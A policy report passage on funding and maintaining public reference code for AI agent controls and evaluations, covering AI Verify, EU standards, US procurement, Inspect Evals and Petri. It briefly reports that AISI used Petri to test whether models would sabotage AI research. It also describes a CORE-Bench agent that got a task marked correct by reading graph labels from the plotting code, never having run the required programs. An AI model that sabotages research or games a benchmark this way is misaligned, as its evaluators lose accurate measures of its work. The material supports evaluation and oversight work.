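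AI Verify sets no pass mark, so two companies can both publish reports while one performs far worse. That made it easier for companies to join but gives customers less to insist on. Singapore and NIST have published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a company can use much of the same evidence for both. The foundation's long list of members shows that companies are interested. To show adoption, the foundation would need to count the contracts or audits that have required a report.

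The European Union offers a stronger incentive. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, gets a "presumption of conformity" if it meets an official European standard. Regulators then assume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider of a biometric system that fully applies the standards may also do its own assessment, while one that doesn't must pay an outside body to do it.

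The presumption comes from following the standard, so a company doesn't get it just by running official code. But a reference implementation and test suite that followed the standard line by line would save each provider from working out the same requirements alone. An obstacle is that European standards bodies sell their documents and hold the copyright. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to standards of this kind, which strengthens the case for open code and tests that quote them.

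The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the standards weren't ready. Companies that prepared for the rules' original start date had to interpret the law themselves, and some of those interpretations will be hard to undo.

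### US federal purchasing

The US government could create demand for reference code by asking its suppliers to match it. The 2026 defence authorisation act orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and put it into its contracting rules. For civilian agencies, White House guidance from April 2025 on buying AI warns against dependence on one vendor and favours products that work with others. The SHARE IT Act of December 2024 requires agencies to share custom-written code with each other but not with the public, so a hospital could not reuse a permission check that an agency had commissioned.

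Encryption offers a model for going further. Federal agencies may use encryption products only if an accredited laboratory has tested them against the FIPS 140 security standard and NIST's validation programme has approved them. Vendors take the test because they would otherwise lose government customers, but they have often waited more than a year for approval. Changing an approved product can mean another submission, although NIST has a faster process for security fixes. Agent controls change much more often than encryption does, so an AI version of the programme would need automatic tests that vendors could run on every release.

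### Whether official code freezes a design or sets too low a bar

Berkeley's networking code is good evidence for the fear that an early design will last too long. McKusick recalls that the team meant its remote-access tools, including rlogin, as stopgaps. Rlogin could be set to rely on another computer to identify the user, and it sent everything unencrypted. It was widely used until the late 1990s, when SSH, an encrypted alternative from 1995, replaced it. According to *Early Unix networking*, a message on an internet history mailing list, Berkeley sometimes defended bugs in its code as late as 1989 by citing their origin.

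One of Berkeley's choices changed the standard. The original TCP specification gave two definitions of where "urgent" data ends, one byte apart. A 1989 standard chose one, but Berkeley's code used the other, as did most systems. In 2011 the internet's standards body rewrote the rule to match the code.

A bad design is hardest to remove when many parties have to change together. A company can replace its sandbox over a weekend without outsiders noticing, but it can't change how its tokens name an agent unless every service that reads those tokens changes too. Governments can therefore publish sandbox code early with little risk, but should mark code for agent identity as a draft until developers have tested the format in rival versions. Torvalds's decision on SELinux shows how to keep a choice open. Ubuntu, another popular version of Linux, uses AppArmor, a competing security system, through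 the connection points that developers built for SELinux.

The other worry is that companies will install the official control, record that they have done so, and do nothing more. Phones running Android 4.3 had SELinux, but it blocked nothing. Google's later tests were better because they checked a running phone. An auditor could similarly send the records service a token with no actor and see whether the service rejects it, instead of asking whether the company has installed the check.

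Even if the official version sets a real minimum, it could make some companies less safe, because those that would have done more may decide it is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 companies have no permission check and each has a 10% chance of a serious incident a year, while 40 have a strong check and a 2% chance each. The official check gives a 4% chance. If 20 of the 40 downgrade to it, expected incidents rise by 0.4 a year. Each company that goes from no check to the official one lowers the total by 0.06, so at least seven of the 60 would have to adopt it for the group to be safer overall.

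That threshold is easy to reach when the control arrives with an ordinary update. It is harder to reach when each company has to find, adapt and install a download, because the companies with no check are also the least likely to look for one. The official check also has to be updated as attacks change. If the 4% rises to 9% because nobody updates the code, the same 20 downgrades add 1.4 incidents a year, while each company that moves from no check to the official one prevents only 0.01. Even if all 60 adopted it, the group would have more incidents than before.

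## Who maintains the code after release

The maintainers of an official check are responsible for updating it. They review changes, fix faults and issue releases. Governments fund new code more readily than this work. A year of maintenance usually costs less than writing the original code, but the cost recurs every year for as long as anyone uses the check.

### What upkeep consists of

Suppose the permission check from the earlier example has been public for a year. A developer at an insurer submits a change that lets it accept tokens from another identity system. A maintainer has to read the change, work out whether it lets in a token that the old version would have refused, ask for tests, and decide whether to impose the extra code on every other user. The same week, a charity complains that the check rejects valid tokens. After an afternoon of testing, the maintainer finds that the code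 is correct and that the clock on the charity's server is four minutes fast, which makes one-minute tokens look expired.

Checks can also break when the software they depend on changes. Some evaluations in the Inspect Evals test collection stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a component they relied on, according to Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that ran the collection. Arcadia also warns that evaluations may keep running after such a change but behave differently without anyone noticing.

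Maintainers have to test each new version before release, which takes a lot of computing for large projects. Every change to Gradle, a popular tool for building software, sets off hundreds of builds and tens of thousands of tests, according to OpenSSF's *Empowering Open Source Security with Scalable Infrastructure* (2026). Amazon covers part of the cost by giving Gradle free cloud computing.

Evaluations are especially laborious to maintain, because a broken tool can make a model look weak. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals. Volunteers worked in five-week cohorts, with one project manager for five to ten engineers. They rewrote published tests to run on Inspect and checked each other's work in pairs. Reviewers read logs by hand to confirm that a leading model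 or a person could complete the questions. Contributors then ran leading models on part of the test and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, because researchers don't always publish their exact settings.

To save money, contributors often ran only 10% to 20% of the questions, or $100 worth. Small samples produce false alarms. If a model's true score is 50%, the standard error on 100 questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points, so even a perfect copy of the test would differ from the true score by more than five points over a quarter of the time. With 400 questions, this would happen about 4% of the time. An engineer has to investigate each false alarm, and the team repeated its manual tests whenever an evaluation changed.

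### What happened to Inspect Evals

AISI launched Inspect Evals in 2024 with Arcadia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. In January 2025, AISI began paying Arcadia to run it. By that autumn, Arcadia had delivered about £110,000 of work and had often paid contractors out of its own budget as well.

More users brought more changes to review, so Arcadia asked AISI to pay for 3.0 full-time staff instead of 1.5. AISI offered £53,000 for September to November 2025. The sum now had to include 20% value-added tax, and it paid for only 1.2 staff.

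Arcadia had set itself response times of three days for a first reply to a proposed change, 24 hours for each later reply, and three days for a reported fault. It calculated from past data that it needed at least 68 engineering hours a week to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45.

Slow upkeep created extra work for the government's own staff. Users at AISI and CAISI told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust the evaluations and had to repeat the quality checks themselves. Arcadia collected these comments for a fundraising appeal, but it had little reason to exaggerate complaints about its own product.

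The appeal asked private donors for $50,000, which would bring the three-month budget to £90,000 and the staff to 3.0. At that rate, upkeep costs £360,000 a year, a little more than the £300,000 assumed for the hypothetical sandbox in the earlier example. Arcadia raised the money. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a fund he distributes for other donors, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

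The donations covered one quarter, and the following year, on 8 May 2026, the project stopped accepting new evaluation code. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the collection, with more than 120 evaluations, had outgrown a single package. The evaluations need conflicting versions of other software. Thorough quality checks also put contributors off, while users wanted evaluations they could rely on.

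Authors now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and add a short entry to a central register. According to Inspect Evals, each entry points to one fixed version of the author's code, which users download. This keeps results comparable over time, but any fault remains until somebody updates the entry. Authors are now responsible for maintaining the code, but many wrote it for a research paper and have moved on to the next one.

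The team has also changed employers. Jay, the project's head of technology, mentioned a restructuring in an undated comment on an online forum. By November, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) listed the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London non-profit some of whose staff used to work on evaluations at Arcadia. The package still lists AISI as its author, but that doesn't show who pays for the upkeep.

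The project is still active, with about one release a week between version 0.22.0 on 25 September and version 0.30.0 on 23 November. But the maintainers now accept code changes only from people they have approved in advance. Everyone else can report faults and upload logs that show them.

### Ways to pay for upkeep

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it covers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
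| Continued state contract | Usually an agency that uses the code | The agency's own needs | A budget cut reaches the project within months |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | The German federal budget | Agreed work on widely used code | New projects have no users to point to |
| Pooled company grants | Companies that depend on the code | Security fixes and audits | Donors choose the projects and can stop giving |
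| Non-profit steward | Donors, members or customers | Continuity when staff or funders change | The steward needs an income too |
| Paid support | Customers | Whatever customers need fixed | Code with no paying customers gets nothing |
| Steward duties under EU law | Nobody in particular | Security policies and reporting | It adds work without money |

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the Sovereign Tech Fund and signs contracts for specific jobs, such as improving a project's tests or its release process. A newer fellowship pays individual maintainers for everyday work. Since 2022, the fund has spent at most about €355,000 on the average project, roughly what Inspect Evals would need for one year. Domenech Burin found no significant rise in contributors, so a funded project probably still depends on the same few people and is in trouble when one leaves.

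In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to help maintainers handle the large number of security reports they receive. Several of the donors build the AI models that produce such reports. OpenSSF and its sister programme Alpha-Omega manage the money. Alpha-Omega had already given out more than $20 million in over 70 grants.

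Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help". He wants OpenSSF's staff to help projects sort through the reports. In IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech*, he says that the core Linux team can cope, but that the 500 most-used open-source projects, which usually have one to five developers each, could use the help. Split evenly among them, the $12.5 million would give each project $25,000, which would pay for one government engineer for less than four weeks at IFP's rate.

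GitHub runs a smaller fund that combines money with security training. Its first two sessions brought in 125 maintainers from 71 projects, who fixed more than 1,100 flaws, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*. Companies understandably fund code that they already run, and GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes support for another 67 projects that AI systems depend on.

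**Non-profit stewards.** A steward is an organisation that takes lasting responsibility for an open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tool *Inspect* needed one because, according to hamel.dev, Allaire wrote it while at AISI only on sabbatical. AISI and Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation, are now credited as its developers. Meridian also provides several Inspect extensions, including Scout, which searches the records of AI agents' work for problems.

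In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri, its AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs. In Petri, one model plays out a situation with the model under test and another scores the transcript. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that AISI had used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Whoever controls the code can change how strict the scoring is. Anthropic wanted other companies and public bodies to see the results as neutral, which would be difficult while Anthropic could rewrite the test used on its own models.

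Because Meridian's role has grown, a funding problem at this one small organisation could now affect users of Inspect, Scout and Petri at once. Some of the work Meridian builds on has even less secure funding. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, an independent developer writes that Meridian based two of its packages on the developer's code, and asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month.

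Other stewards vary widely in their resources. According to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million.

Customers who pay Red Hat for support help fund the upkeep of SELinux. The company Tidelift paid maintainers directly, with money from businesses that used their code. Both approaches depend on customers who would suffer if the code broke. A sandbox that banks run might attract such customers, but many evaluation tools are used by academics and small non-profits, which have little to spend.

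The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is the first major law to create a legal category for open-source stewards, which are organisations, other than manufacturers, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward has to write a security policy, cooperate with regulators and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Regulators can't fine stewards for breaking these rules, and the Act places no duties on individual volunteers.

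Manufacturers have most of the duties under the law. They must check the open-source parts in their products, tell the maintainers about any flaw they find, and share the fix if they write one. They must normally support a product for at least five years. Their reporting duties began in September 2026, and most of the law is due to apply from December 2027.

A company that sells an AI agent in Europe with the open permission check inside could no longer fix a flaw in its own copy without reporting it. This would weaken one of the main objections to permissive licences. But the law doesn't require manufacturers to pay the maintainers, who will receive more reports. A government that funds a small steward should expect to pay for handling those reports as well.

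### When public support stops

Australian researchers built seL4, a kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification says. In 2009 the proof was about 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of code. Changing the code can require changing the proof, which very few people can do, so losing the team would have been far worse than losing the developers of an ordinary program.

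The national science agency, CSIRO, took over the research group and in 2021 decided to stop funding it. The seL4 kernel survived, and because its developers had set up the seL4 Foundation under the Linux Foundation a year earlier, the project already had members and an organisation outside CSIRO. The University of New South Wales kept a research group, and several former staff founded a company, Proofcraft, that sells proof work on the kernel. None of this would have been possible if CSIRO alone had controlled the code under a closed licence.

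The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a single name, so that vendors, scanning tools and hospital technicians can all refer to it the same way. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme under a federal contract. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment.

Members of the CVE board announced a foundation so that no single government would control the programme, and European organisations promoted lists of their own. One backup list is a sensible precaution, but several competing lists could again give the same flaw several names, which the CVE list was meant to prevent. An official format for agent identity would have the same problem if its funding stopped.

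DARPA paid the contractor Two Six Technologies to build Armory, a toolkit for testing whether AI models can withstand deliberately misleading inputs. The funding came from a research programme on that subject and ended with it in 2024. No foundation backed the toolkit. The same programme also supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which does a related job. IBM created that toolbox before the programme started and gave it to a Linux Foundation group in 2020. New versions continued to appear after DARPA's funding ended.

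seL4 and IBM's toolbox both had an owner other than the public funder before the money ran out. A funder could make this a condition of the original grant, and ask for a named steward and a plan for the first three years after release. That costs little compared with rebuilding a team that has already dispersed.

### Whether funded projects are more secure

Maintenance funding could keep maintainers busy without making their code safer. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security*, published in April 2024, was an early large-scale attempt to measure the link between funding and security. It covered about 1,000 of the most popular packages in each of two collections, PyPI (Python) and npm (JavaScript). A program searched for six kinds of funding, including GitHub sponsorship and money from Tidelift. OpenSSF's Scorecard rated each project from zero to ten on security practices such as signing releases,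 testing changes and fixing known flaws.

Python projects with any of the six kinds of funding tended to score higher. Those with money from Tidelift, the fundraising platform Open Collective or a GitHub sponsorship for the whole project scored about a point or more above the rest. For npm, only Open Collective and project-wide GitHub sponsorship were associated with a better overall score. Projects with several funders also did better, starting at two funders for Python and three for npm. However, funded npm projects were less likely to use tools that update their dependencies.

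The researchers' answer to whether money buys better security was "kind of". Their data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether funding or good security came first, and a well-run project is more likely to have someone who can apply for money. The search recorded whether a project had a funder but not how much it received. Scorecard measures security practices, not breaches, so if a project spent its whole grant on an audit that found ten serious flaws, its score might not change.

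Tidelift's *New data showing the impact of paying maintainers* reports that paying maintainers to improve their projects' Scorecard scores works. According to Atlantic Council researchers, Tidelift followed 26 projects for 20 months and paid their maintainers specifically to pass some of the Scorecard checks. The projects' scores rose steadily, while the average for other projects stayed level or fell.

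This shows that the scores changed with payment, although Tidelift is assessing its own service and gave few details of its comparison group. It doesn't show that the code had fewer flaws. Asked whether they would continue the work without payment, 55% of the maintainers were neutral or thought it unlikely, which suggests that the improvement from a one-off grant would be temporary.

### Whether AI makes upkeep cheaper

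AI coding tools can write a fix in minutes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it. Zorz reports that six specialists writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council think the tools are making open-source software harder to maintain. They accept that AI-written code may improve, but people will still have to assess the larger volume of it.

The review workload depends on the number of changes and the hours each one takes. Arcadia had 45 of the 68 hours it needed, so it would have had to cut the review time per change by about a third to keep its promises. If AI tools had also doubled the number of changes, it would have had to cut that time by two-thirds.

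Inspect Evals has tried to save maintainers time. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* describes an AI model that reviews each change before a person does. Contributors may use coding agents, but they have to review and test the result and write their own replies to the maintainers' comments. Building such tools also takes time. Jay wrote that work on agents had taken up most of one quarter.

AI may help more with checking evaluations, because people can't read everything that an agent does during a long test. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that check test transcripts for four faults: the agent can see the answer, a tool is broken, the answer is easy to guess, or the instructions omit the required answer format. Human reviewers graded 742 transcripts to measure how well the scanners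 worked.

The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used tests. One task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, required the agent to run three programs and report the labels on the graph they produced. The agent read the labels in the code that draws the graph and never ran the programs. A human skimming the final answers would have marked the answer correct.

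The scanners also raised many false alarms. They flagged almost every run of one hacking test, probably because hacking involves looking for information that the agent isn't supposed to have. People therefore had to check the flags.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts a reviewer needs to see before concluding that fewer than 5% contain a fault. If 5% do and a person notices 80% of faults, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one. The chance of seeing none in *n* transcripts is 0.96ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 75. An automated scanner that detects only half of the faults needs about 120 transcripts to reach the same conclusion, and reading the extra 60% takes very little computing. This works best for tests that are mostly sound, because a person has to check every alarm and a bad test produces many.

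AI may also change what maintainers want from strangers. If a maintainer's own coding agent can write the fix, a clear fault report with logs is more useful than a stranger's code, which someone must check for mistakes and for sabotage like that in XZ Utils. Inspect Evals' rule on approved contributors fits this reasoning, and other small projects may well copy it.

The rule could make it harder to find the next maintainers. Matt Fisher, a software engineer in Melbourne with 20 years' experience, joined Arcadia's programme as a volunteer in July 2024. Six months later he was the main senior engineer on Inspect Evals.
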